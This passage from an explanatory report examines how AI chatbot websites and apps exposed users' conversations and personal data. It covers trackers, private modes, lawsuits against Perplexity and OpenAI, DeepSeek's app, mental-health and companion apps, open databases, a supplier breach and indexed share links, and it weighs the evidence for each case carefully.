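One study's figure of 17 out of 20 and the other's of 21 out of 42 measure different things.

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 general-purpose chatbots | 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised tools |
| Prompts | One | Two, in separate chats |
| Other actions | None | Moving between chats |
| Content that counts | Prompt, keyword, title, chat address or identifier | Whole title or whole prompt |
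| Recipients that count | Any outside company | Companies that provide advertising, analytics or behavioural tracking |

Bekos and colleagues tested every chatbot that Jazlan and colleagues did except OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Among the 19 shared chatbots, Jazlan and colleagues describe four (Claude, Genspark, Kimi and Manus) that passed a title containing the prompt or a keyword to an outside company, while Bekos and colleagues found nine that leaked titles, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

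The longer sessions probably explain much of the increase. ChatOn leaked chat titles only when the user opened an earlier chat, which nobody did in the single-prompt study. Claude is on the shorter list but not the longer one, perhaps because Jazlan and colleagues counted a single keyword as a leak, while Bekos and colleagues required the whole title.

The results for Clarity are harder to reconcile. Jazlan and colleagues saw it receive exact prompts from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, but Bekos and colleagues didn't find any of these chatbots leaking prompts, and SeaArt isn't on their list of leaking platforms at all. The companies may have changed their settings between the two tests. The search methods may also matter, because Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data first, while Bekos and colleagues describe looking for plain and web-encoded text. But the latter search still found prompts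 going to Clarity from ZenoChat and Writesonic.

Together, the two studies tested 26 general-purpose chatbots and found seven that sent prompts verbatim to outside companies. The seven were ChatOn, Genspark, Kimi, SeaArt, Writesonic, You.com and ZenoChat. The best-known products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are not among them.

### Private mode as a comparison

Seven of the 20 chatbots in the single-prompt study offered a private or temporary chat: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen. Jazlan and colleagues repeated the pregnancy question in this mode and saw none of them expose the chat's content or the user's identity to an outside company.

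Tracking also fell in private mode, but the totals are not directly comparable. The team counted 178 pairs of a chatbot and an outside domain in normal mode, which covered all 20 chatbots, and 13 pairs in private mode, which covered only seven. Part of the drop comes from leaving out the other 13 chatbots, including heavy users of trackers such as SeaArt and Genspark.

The absence of exposure in private mode is better evidence, because some of the seven did expose data in normal mode. Claude and Mistral sent names and email addresses to Intercom, and Perplexity sent a hashed email address to Singular. These exposures disappeared in private mode, even though the user typed the same prompt into the same company's product, presumably with the same model. The comparison is close to a wrapper swap on a live product, but not a perfect one, because private mode usually switches off memory as well.

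The comparison has two gaps. None of the three chatbots that sent readable conversations to Clarity offered a private mode, so the comparison doesn't cover the most serious leak in the study. The team also started recording only when the private chat began, to exclude traffic from the normal page, but Intercom's widget had sent its data when the normal page loaded. A user who opens the normal page and then switches to a private chat may already have exposed their name and email address.

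When companies describe private chats, they generally cover storage, training and personalisation, and rarely mention trackers. A company could therefore add trackers to its private mode without contradicting what it tells users.

### How the companies responded

ChatGPT and Grok were among the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles in the longer sessions. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that both sites had removed the trackers responsible by the time the tests with the modified browser began, but they don't report why. Both products continued to work without the trackers, so running a chatbot doesn't require these leaks.

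The team notified the other leaking platforms. TheLawGPT fixed its leak by changing the tracker's settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the findings to their staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving them. The paper reports no fixes by these six.

Several of the companies whose sites leaked chat titles to advertising trackers promise in their privacy policies not to sell or share data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues suspect that the companies had not fully considered what the trackers collect by default. Similarly, the developer of the Hots&Cots app did not know that his product contained Huawei code. Jazlan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt name some of the companies that receive data but omit Microsoft Clarity. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenRouter listed a broad set of the outside companies on their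 sites and described the data they share.

### The lawsuits against Perplexity and OpenAI

On March 31, 2026, a Utah man sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in San Francisco, alleging that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations with Perplexity, even in its "Incognito" mode (Claims Journal, 2026). Perplexity's communications chief told Redwood City Pulse that the company had not received such a lawsuit and could not verify its claims. The case ended on May 6 after the plaintiff dropped it, so the allegations were not tested in court, according to PPC Land's *perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*.

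The audits offer little support for the allegations against Perplexity. Jazlan and colleagues saw the hashed email address go to Singular, but saw no conversation content reach an outside company in either mode. Bekos and colleagues tested Perplexity in May and did not find it leaking titles or prompts. But Perplexity could have changed its site after the complaint, so these results can't show what happened before it. A separate suit from November 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026), concerns the company's Comet browser, not trackers on its chatbot website.

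OpenAI faced two similar suits in May 2026. Saje Lim filed the earlier one in the Northern District of California, alleging that tracking code from Meta and Google on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries and identifying information to those companies without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026).

Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued in the southern district on May 13. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, describes the same page-title mechanism the researchers found. Couture alleges that ChatGPT used a query's topic as the browser tab's title, and that Meta's code sent this topic to Meta with cookies containing the user's Facebook ID. She alleges that Google also received the queries, along with a hashed email address and a cookie containing the user's Google profile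 ID.

Her lawyers write that Google can "decrypt" the hashed address. Google cannot reverse a hash, but it could identify an existing customer just as well by matching the hash to an address it already holds.

The longer audit supports part of Couture's account. Bekos and colleagues found ChatGPT sending titles to Meta and email addresses to Google in the month she sued, but they did not find it sending titles to Google. They used test accounts, so they can't confirm what happened to Couture's own queries.

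Couture wants to represent other ChatGPT users in the United States and relies partly on a California privacy law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Her lawyers describe the exposure of the shared data and its use for targeted advertising, but no further injury, such as an insurer refusing someone a policy because of a ChatGPT query.

In August, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that Couture had consented by accepting its terms of use and privacy policy, which it says inform users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Legal consent can rest on terms that a user accepted without reading, so a court could rule for OpenAI even if queries that Couture intended only for ChatGPT were exposed to Meta. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

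## Chatbot apps on phones: DeepSeek, health and companion apps

DeepSeek's website was among those that sent chat titles to trackers in 2026, but regulators had started asking about its phone app more than a year earlier. The app reached the top of Apple's US store in late January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had also published the weights of R1, the model behind the app. Other companies could therefore run the same model without DeepSeek's software, and users could do a wrapper swap themselves, which they usually can't.

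### What DeepSeek's app sent

NowSecure (2025), which sells app testing, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and published its results on February 6. The company had a commercial reason to make the app sound dangerous, but it also published network addresses and test code that others could use to check its work.

iPhones normally stop apps from sending data without encryption. DeepSeek's developers had switched this protection off for the whole app. When a user first opened it, the app registered the phone over an unencrypted connection. Anyone who could watch the network could read the phone's language, its operating system and an identifier that reappeared in later requests, and could alter the data on the way. The chat requests on NowSecure's list all used encrypted connections, however. Its summary warns about exposed prompts, but the unencrypted traffic it documents consisted of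 registration and device data.

The app also used Triple DES, an outdated cipher, with a key stored in the app's code, where anyone who took the app apart could find it. According to Krebs on Security (2025), a security journalist's website, the app encrypted parts of the responses from DeepSeek's servers. In NowSecure's trace, the cipher protected a user ID, which matters much less than a conversation.

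Unencrypted data and easily found keys are old mistakes, and both had turned up in the 2018 test of children's apps.

NowSecure also saw the app send device and performance data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. One Volcengine address led to a US server on an American telecoms company's network, so a tester who checked only the server's location would have missed that the data was going to a Chinese company.

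### The prompts that went to Volcano Engine

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could ask DeepSeek for documents, which a testing firm can't do. DeepSeek launched in South Korea on January 15, 2025, and withdrew its app from the app stores a month later at the commission's request, although existing users could keep using it. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting consent or mentioning it in the privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the text of users' prompts, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

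DeepSeek admitted the transfers to Volcano Engine. It told the commission that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations, and that nobody would use the data for marketing. The commission answered that none of this required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

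The prompts may well have been sent on from DeepSeek's back end. NowSecure's list shows chat requests going to DeepSeek's own servers, and DeepSeek described Volcano Engine as a cloud supplier. If so, no test on a phone could have found the most serious exposure in the case.

It is unclear how many people this affected. The commission estimated 1.5 million, apparently by multiplying about 50,000 daily users by the service's 30 days, which would count a daily user 30 times. But its total could be about right, because a market research firm estimated that 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea used DeepSeek in a single week of January, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*.

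DeepSeek's privacy policy omitted the transfers to Volcano Engine and listed users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms" among the data the company collected. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek told investigators that it had written the keystroke passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. An auditor who relied on the policy would have missed the transfers and reported keystroke collection that apparently never happened.

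The app returned to South Korean stores on April 28. The new policy named the four foreign recipients, and users could now refuse to have their input used for training. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine. When downloads resumed, an official said the commission had not yet verified the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

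European regulators focused on DeepSeek's storage of data in China. Italy banned the company from processing Italian users' data on January 30, 2025, and the ban was still in force a year later. In June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of unlawful data transfers to China, but neither company removed it.

Christakis and Raj doubt the legal basis of the Berlin complaint. EU guidelines reserve "transfer" for data that one organisation passes to another outside the EU. A person in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app sends the data directly to a Chinese company, so the transfer rules probably don't apply, although the EU's rules on security and transparency may. The argument is about which law DeepSeek broke, since the prompts end up on Chinese servers either way. Someone who knowingly installs a Chinese app might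 expect that, but would have no reason to expect a copy to go to Volcano Engine.

### The same model without the app

NowSecure advised organisations that wanted DeepSeek's model to run it on their own machines or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. Both options use the same weights but avoid the unencrypted registration, the weak cipher and DeepSeek's arrangement with Volcano Engine. The new host might make its own mistakes.

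The complaint that DeepSeek censors its answers still applies when the model moves to a new host. In April 2025 a US House committee alleged that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party, Radio Free Asia reported. The committee blamed both automated filters and biases built into the model. A new host can leave out the filters, but NowSecure warns that the built-in censorship remains unless someone modifies the model.

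### Mental-health apps and their privacy policies

DeepSeek's users may have typed some private things, but people open a mental-health app specifically to discuss private matters. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of such apps. The researchers chose 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching, ten of which they classed as AI companions or chatbots. They listed the trackers in each app's code, recorded traffic from a real phone, and compared the results with the disclosures in the developers' privacy policies.

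They report that 18 of the 20 apps they ran (90%) failed to disclose at least half of their embedded trackers. Only MindDoc and Rosebud named more than half. The team could not run the other five apps, which required a code from an employer, clinic or other organisation. Across all 25 apps, the team found 127 instances of tracker code, and the policies named 19 of them.

This is strong evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of spying. The most common trackers were Google's Firebase and Crashlytics, which many developers use to count users and diagnose crashes. But 14 of the 20 apps contacted at least one advertising or attribution service (attribution services identify which advertisement led someone to install an app). EU law allows companies to list categories of recipients instead of names, but Georgiou and colleagues argue that phrases such as "service providers" are too vague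 to count as categories.

The team typed a marked phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", into 12 apps to see where it went. In the five whose traffic they could read, it went to the app's own servers. They report no case of it reaching a tracker, but the traffic of the other seven stayed encrypted. Across all 20 apps in the study, they could read the traffic of eight and saw only the destinations for the rest. The audits of chatbot websites found trackers copying whole prompts. Nobody has shown the same for these phone apps, perhaps because phone traffic is harder to decrypt.

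A tracking company can learn something sensitive about a user without seeing any of the conversation. Advertising SDKs commonly send an advertising identifier that is the same in every app on the phone. A company with code in both a therapy app and a shopping app can therefore infer that a particular shopper is seeking help. The team did not check which identifiers each tracker received, so this describes what the companies could do.

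The study's other headline figure, 56%, is the share of all 25 apps whose privacy policies mention sending user data to an outside AI provider. It doesn't measure how many apps actually do so. Of these 14 policies, five name the providers and nine use general terms such as "AI services". The other 11 apps include Talkie, Ash and Neurofit, whose main feature is an AI chatbot. Their developers may run their own models or may have left the provider out of the policy.

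Traffic from the phone rarely shows which AI companies receive a conversation, because most apps send it to their own back end first. Rosebud, a journaling app, was a partial exception because it downloaded a list of the models it uses. The list included Google's Gemma, although Rosebud's policy names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. Gemma is an open model that other companies can host, so the list doesn't prove that Google received anyone's journal.

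Eleven of the 21 apps that could request the camera or microphone left at least one of these permissions undisclosed. Developers' replies suggest that some of the permissions were included by accident. Limbic's developers said their app never uses the microphone. Intercom's support SDK had added the permission when they built the app, and the developers promised to remove it. Noah's developers said their app didn't use the camera permission it declared.

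Three of the 25 developers had replied by November 19, 2026, four days after the team wrote to them. One of them, Hapday, had already updated its policy to name its analytics services and its AI providers, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Sixteen health chatbots, six untroubled tests

*On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (Wairimu and Iwaya, 2025) examines chatbots closer to Ana's medicine app. It covers 16 Android apps for medical questions, mental health and fitness, with installs ranging from 1,000 to more than 10 million. The apps are not named, for legal reasons. Static analysis found trackers in 15 of the 16.

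The pair could test only 13 of the 16 apps, because the other three detected the test environment and would not run. Seven of the 13 crashed often, and the other six ran without reported trouble. The pair collected useful data from the apps that crashed, but repeated crashes could easily make the test miss a tracker that starts only when the user opens a chat. Finding no tracker in one of those seven apps is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

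The gap matters because running an app can change its tracker count a lot. One app had six trackers in its code and 14 when it ran. The only app with no trackers found in its code was one of the three that would not run, but its privacy policy mentions Google Analytics, so all 16 apps may have trackers.

The missing tests could also make health chatbots look less secure than they are. Developers often block test environments to keep attackers out, so the apps that couldn't be tested may be among the better protected. The study is good evidence that certain flaws exist, but with 16 apps and so many failed runs, it gives only a weak indication of how common they are.

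The worst flaw was unprotected databases. Three of the chatbots stored data in Google's Firebase and left it open to anyone with the database's web address, even without running the app. One of these databases contained prompts, the chatbot's replies and access keys for other services. Wairimu and Iwaya couldn't tell whether the conversations came from real users or test accounts. The app that used this database had only about 5,000 installs, but an open database also exposed conversations from Chat & Ask AI, a far more popular app.

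Seven of the 16 apps had a debugging feature switched on that could let an attacker inspect and change the web content they displayed. Wairimu and Iwaya compare this with an earlier study of health apps in general, which found similar weaknesses in half of them. One developer traced the problem to an outdated SDK from another company.

### Companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and users may reveal even more to it than they would to a health chatbot. Few academic audits have examined these apps' traffic. Georgiou and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined 30 companion apps by hand but did not inspect their code or traffic. Their own sample includes two of the best-known apps, Replika and Talkie, each with more than 10 million installs.

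Talkie had the most trackers of any app in the sample, with 21 in its code and none named in its policy. When the team used it, it contacted eight advertising networks, including those of Google, TikTok and Unity. Replika had six trackers in its code and contacted four of them, including Facebook's, and its policy named none. The difference between the two companion apps seems commercial, since free apps often earn money from advertisements and each advertising network adds its own code. In April 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million over its privacy notices and weak age checks.

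Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes more dangerous flaws but gives less evidence for them. Oversecured, which sells app security tools, doesn't name the apps because their developers had not fixed the flaws. It also doesn't say how many apps it tested, so its report can't show how common the problems are.

Oversecured found that any other app on the phone could insert code into one companion app's chat window. A malicious app could then read the conversation or add messages that appeared to come from the companion. A productivity chatbot contained its developer's OpenAI key and a private key for a Google Cloud project called "invoice_maker". Anyone who extracted the keys could run up the developer's OpenAI bill and access the developer's billing records. They might also have been able to access users' conversations if the developer stored them in the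 same project, but Oversecured did not establish whether it did. The report describes no actual attack.

Oversecured says that every flaw it found was in the wrapper. That is true of the examples it describes, but its scanner looks for mistakes in app code, so it could hardly have found a fault in a model.

### Which of these flaws depend on AI

For most of these findings, another ordinary model would have made no difference, and an app without AI could have had the same flaw.

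| Finding | Would another model have prevented it? | Could an app without AI have the same flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's unencrypted device data | No | Yes |
| Prompts sent to Volcano Engine | No | Yes, with private messages or search terms |
| Undisclosed trackers | No | Yes |
| Unused microphone permission from an SDK | No | Yes |
| Open databases of chats | No | Yes, with any stored messages |
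| Code inserted into a companion's chat window | No | Yes, if the app displays web content |
| Censorship built into DeepSeek's model | Yes | Only in another form, such as filtered search results |
| Chats sent to an outside model provider | Only if the app's maker hosted the replacement | No |

Mental-health apps were already sending data to Google and Facebook before generative AI became widespread. Georgiou and colleagues cite a study from that period by Huckvale and colleagues, in which 29 of 36 apps for depression or quitting smoking sent data to one or both companies. The samples and methods differ too much for a comparison to show whether chatbots have made tracking worse.

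People may share more intimate information with a chatbot app than with a mood tracker. Ana might use a mood tracker to record that she felt low on Tuesday, but she might tell a chatbot why, in her own words and with other people's names. Users may also misjudge who is legally required to keep this information private. Georgiou and colleagues cite interviews with 21 people who used general chatbots for mental-health support. Some interviewees wrongly believed that protections like those of HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covered what they typed.

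Stolen therapy records have harmed people with no AI model involved. In 2020 criminals demanded a ransom from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after copying its patient database. The company refused, and the records of about 36,000 patients became public. Georgiou and colleagues write that the criminals extorted many of the patients and that a few killed themselves. A chatbot company that stores similar confessions takes on the same risk, possibly for many more people and without a clinic's legal duties.

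Older apps had no equivalent of the model provider. Switching from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's would only change which outside company receives Ana's words. The app's maker could instead host an open model itself, such as DeepSeek's, so the exposure depends more on where the model runs than on which model it is.

Some apps send the model's answers on to other companies. Rocky, a coaching app, reads its messages aloud using Amazon's Polly speech service. Georgiou and colleagues saw the app send Amazon the text of each coaching message and store the recordings under file names that contained the spoken sentence. Rocky's policy doesn't mention Amazon or speech synthesis. The app also contained a permanent key to an Amazon account. The team did not use the key and reported it to the developer.

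An app maker's choice about data can create a problem in the model if the company trains on that data. The policies of Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper allow training AI on what users write, while those of Stoic and Wysa rule it out. Replika rules it out for other companies' models but trains its own safety software on anonymised parts of messages. If a developer trains a model on a user's private disclosures, deleting the account won't reliably remove them from the weights, and a later version of the model could repeat them to someone else.

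## How private chats became public: open databases, a supplier breach and share links

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker, the Turkish company Codeway, claims more than 50 million users. In early 2026 the press reported that a security researcher known as Harry could read users' conversations because Codeway had left its database open.

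404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes the exposed data, which included each user's complete chat history with times, the name the user had given the chatbot, and the model the user had picked. Some people had asked how to kill themselves painlessly, and others how to make meth.

The cause is easy to assign because Chat & Ask AI let users switch between three companies' models. Users in effect carried out the model swap themselves, and it protected nobody. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude changed only one entry in the exposed record. Fox News points out that Chat & Ask AI stores the chats, even though those companies run the models.

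### How a database rule can let everyone in

Codeway kept the chats in Firebase, Google's ready-made back end for apps. In an older design, the app requests data from the developer's server, which controls what is sent back. An app that uses Firebase often contacts the database directly. Anyone who takes the app apart can find the database's address, so protection depends on access rules that the developer writes and the database applies to each request.

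| Rule, in plain words | Who could read Ana's chats |
|---|---|
| Allow every request | Anyone with the database's address |
| Allow anyone who has logged in | Anyone who creates an account |
| Allow only the user whose ID is on the chat | Ana |

A rule that requires only a login checks that a visitor has an account, not that a particular chat belongs to them, so any logged-in user could open anyone's chats. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* warns developers about this mistake and asks them to confirm that they want every logged-in user to have access.

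According to 404 Media, Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and Codeway's setup gave such users access to its stored data. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) instead uses the example of a cruder mistake, leaving the access rules fully public. Either mistake would have given strangers access to the data. 404 Media's version is probably closer to what happened, because it relied on the researcher himself and on emails it had seen.

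A tester could have found the fault with two accounts and no model. The tester types a distinctive phrase into a chat on the first account, then uses the second account to request that chat from the database. If the phrase comes back, the database's access rule is wrong. Recording the app's traffic would not have revealed the fault, because it would only have shown chats going to the app's own database.

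According to heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*, Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, but apparently looks for malware and breaches of its rules rather than faults in a developer's back end.

Malwarebytes reports that Codeway fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing from Harry. The open database had also exposed data from users of the company's other apps. According to The CyberWire, Codeway did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

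It is well established that the chats were exposed, but not that anyone misused them. Harry extracted a sample of a million messages to analyse. The published accounts don't identify anyone else who copied the chats, but someone could have done so unnoticed, and only the access logs could rule that out.

### Two sets of figures from one researcher

Harry told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. AppleInsider reports that Firehound, a public registry of leaking iPhone apps, listed 380 million messages from over 18 million users of the same app, among more than 406 million exposed files and records. Harry also set up Firehound, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

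Growth between the two counts can't explain the difference, because one count has more messages and the other has more users. The counts may cover different things. Subtracting the 380 million messages from the 406 million files and records leaves about 26 million. If most of those were user profiles, roughly 25 million people might have had an account, and 18 million of them a saved chat. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the message counts differ.

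Harry's sample contained a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 each. That falls between the 12 per user implied by 404 Media's figures and the 21 implied by Firehound's, so it doesn't settle the matter either. It is safest to say that the database exposed at least 300 million messages from roughly 20 million people.

### Why "196 of 198" is not a leak rate

When Firehound became widely known in January 2026, it listed 198 iPhone apps, of which 196 exposed user data. These figures don't show that almost every AI app leaks, because the proportion depends on how apps came to be on the list. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that 196 out of 198 "mostly AI-powered" apps leaked data. Readers may overgeneralize from this figure because the summary doesn't explain how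 the apps came to be on the list.

Firehound collects apps that leak data, as 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* explains, so its 99% figure doesn't measure how common leaks are among apps in general. Harry also removes an app once its developer confirms a fix, so the share would stay close to 100% even if most developers fixed their apps. The list includes categories other than AI, such as education, entertainment and fitness, and heise notes that the selection criteria are unclear.

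Another of Harry's figures is closer to a rate because, unlike the registry's count, it includes apps that passed. Malwarebytes reports that he scanned 200 iPhone apps for the Firebase fault and found it in 103. But Malwarebytes doesn't explain how he chose the 200 or how many of them used AI. He may well have started with apps that looked poorly secured, so the result can't be applied to the whole App Store.

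### Open storage at 302.ai

Users of Chat & Ask AI knew the app's name, but many of the people whose chats were open at 302.ai had probably never heard of it. 302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and some businesses build their own chatbots on it. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open a 302.ai storage folder on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The folder held 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

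Images, videos and audio made up about 98% of the 22.72 terabytes leaked, so the leak's size is a poor guide to how much conversation it contained. Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs, which were under 1% of the files, and more than 26,000 ZIP archives that also contained conversation data. The logs recorded the prompt, answer, model, time and cost. Some included home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed themselves.

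Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker. Messages passed through a reseller between the manufacturer and the company behind the model, and the reseller kept copies. Customers would have expected the manufacturer, and perhaps the model company, to read their messages, but few would have guessed that a reseller had them too.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain how it had happened, and it found no evidence that criminals had obtained the files. This fault is simpler to test for than the one in Chat & Ask AI because the tester doesn't need an account. The tester requests a list of the folder's files without logging in, and the server should refuse.

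The leak came from a fault in 302.ai's storage and is not evidence of a breach at any of the model companies. Using a different model would again have changed only one entry in each log.

In November 2025, the security company Varonis discovered a flaw in a Google chatbot platform. It let someone who had already taken over one chatbot silently watch its conversations, impersonate it and, in some cases, interfere with other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project. Google patched the flaw in June 2026, and Varonis found no sign that attackers had used it, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

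### Planting secrets to catch misuse

"No evidence of misuse" can mean that nobody misused the data or that nobody was in a position to notice. In 2026, the security researcher HD Moore ran a test that could partly distinguish between the two, and the security company Dragos published the results in November.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a password, a web address or an access key for an empty Amazon cloud account. The team sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the systems where it could be used, so if anyone tried a secret, the team would know which provider had received it.

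*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that strangers opened the planted web addresses and used the Amazon keys. The researchers concluded that attackers had broken into three providers without the providers knowing. They also found that resellers had logged prompts and that some services had ignored privacy settings.

A used key is stronger evidence than an opened address, since security software sometimes opens links automatically to check them. The method misses anyone who reads prompts without using the secrets, so the access it detects is a minimum. But unlike a traffic test, it can reveal what happens to a prompt on a company's servers. If someone had planted such keys in 302.ai's chats before the exposure, there might now be better evidence on whether criminals found the chats.

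### What the attacker took from Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used platform.openai.com, the website where software developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. An attacker broke into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. Mixpanel discovered the breach on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on November 25. OpenAI announced it the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

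| Possibly in the stolen data | Not in it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses | Chats, prompts and answers |
| Approximate location (city, state, country) | Passwords and access keys |
| Browser and operating system | Payment details and government IDs |
| The website the visitor came from | Records of how customers used the models |
| User or organisation ID | Session tokens, which keep a user logged in |

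OpenAI first described those affected as users of its API. On December 19 it said they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified these users at the same time as everyone else affected.

OpenAI wrote, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." The intruder was in Mixpanel's systems, but Mixpanel had the data because OpenAI had chosen to use its analytics on the site. That makes Mixpanel's code part of the wrapper. A different model would not have prevented the breach, and an online shop that used Mixpanel in the same way could have lost the same kind of data.

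The evidence here is stronger than for Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai, because someone with no right to the data took it. It is less clear whether anyone then used it. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the names, email addresses and user IDs to write convincing phishing messages, but it reported no such case.

Recording the traffic from the developer site could have shown which personal details went to Mixpanel, and led testers to question why an analytics company needed customers' names when a random number is usually enough to count visits. Finding the weakness that let the attacker in would have required a security review of Mixpanel itself. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach and announced wider security reviews of its suppliers.

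The attacker could take only what OpenAI had chosen to send the supplier, and OpenAI says the affected data contained no chats. A similar theft from a session replay service such as Clarity could have included people's prompts.

### Share buttons, public feeds and search engines

Some chats became public through share links, without a broken rule or an intruder. Most chatbots have a share button, which typically creates a web page with a copy of the chat at a long, unguessable address. Anyone who has the address can open the page. If a user sends the link to someone who posts it on a forum, a search engine can follow it and add the page to its results, unless the page carries an instruction not to list it.

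In 2025 ChatGPT's sharing menu had a checkbox that let search engines find the chat. OpenAI removed the option that summer, after journalists found personal conversations through Google. Meta gave its Meta AI app a public feed of users' chats. Users had to choose to post there, but some posted questions about their health or legal troubles, apparently without realising that strangers would see them.

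The same problem kept coming back. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by August 2025 search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions. *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) describes how, almost a year later, anyone could find thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude on Google, with contents ranging from crypto keys to medical records. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

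Four companies with four different models had much the same problem, which strongly suggests that the design of the products caused it. It is harder to say how many of these chats count as exposures, because some users wanted an audience. Someone who shares a recipe, for example, loses nothing when Google lists it. The figure of 370,000 covers all indexed chats, including any that users were happy to make public.

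Ordinary security tests could easily miss this fault, because the software may be working as its designers intended. Two other tests would help. In the first, the tester shares a chat containing a made-up word, posts the link on a public page and searches for the word a few weeks later. The second is a usability test, in which people who have never used the product press the share button and then say who they think can read the chat. The design is at fault if many of them answer "only my friend" when the page is open to search engines.

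Sharing pages have also led to confirmed harm, though not to the people whose chats leaked. In December 2025 criminals bought search advertisements aimed at Mac users trying to free up disk space. The advertisements led to shared ChatGPT and Grok chats with instructions that installed malware that stole the victims' data, according to AppleInsider. The criminals wanted these chats to be public, probably because a page on a chatbot company's own website looked more trustworthy than one on an unknown site.

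The model may have played a part in that attack, but AppleInsider doesn't explain how the criminals produced the text. If the model wrote the harmful instructions, a refusal would have made the trick harder, and so would a product without public chat pages.

### Apps that an AI helped to write

It is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote Chat & Ask AI's faulty rule. heise suspects that developers made many of the apps on Firehound's list with AI, but 9to5Mac cautions that nobody can claim this with certainty. AI was certainly involved in apps built with Lovable, which turns a written description into a working web app so that people who can't program can publish software.

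Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, examined Lovable apps together with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which published the story on November 3, 2026. The company searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It concentrated on those that store data in Supabase, the back end that Lovable connects most often. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) gives the results:

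| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 |
| Projects connected to Supabase | 34,545 |
| Sites that sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 |
| Sites where those entries included email addresses | 7,403 |

The third number looks worse than it is, because some databases hold data that every visitor should be able to load, such as a restaurant's menu. The email addresses that 30% of sites sent are more worrying, but Crissy Field warns that this is not a confirmed leak rate, because some addresses were public contacts or test data. Projects in Common Crawl are also not representative of all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems.

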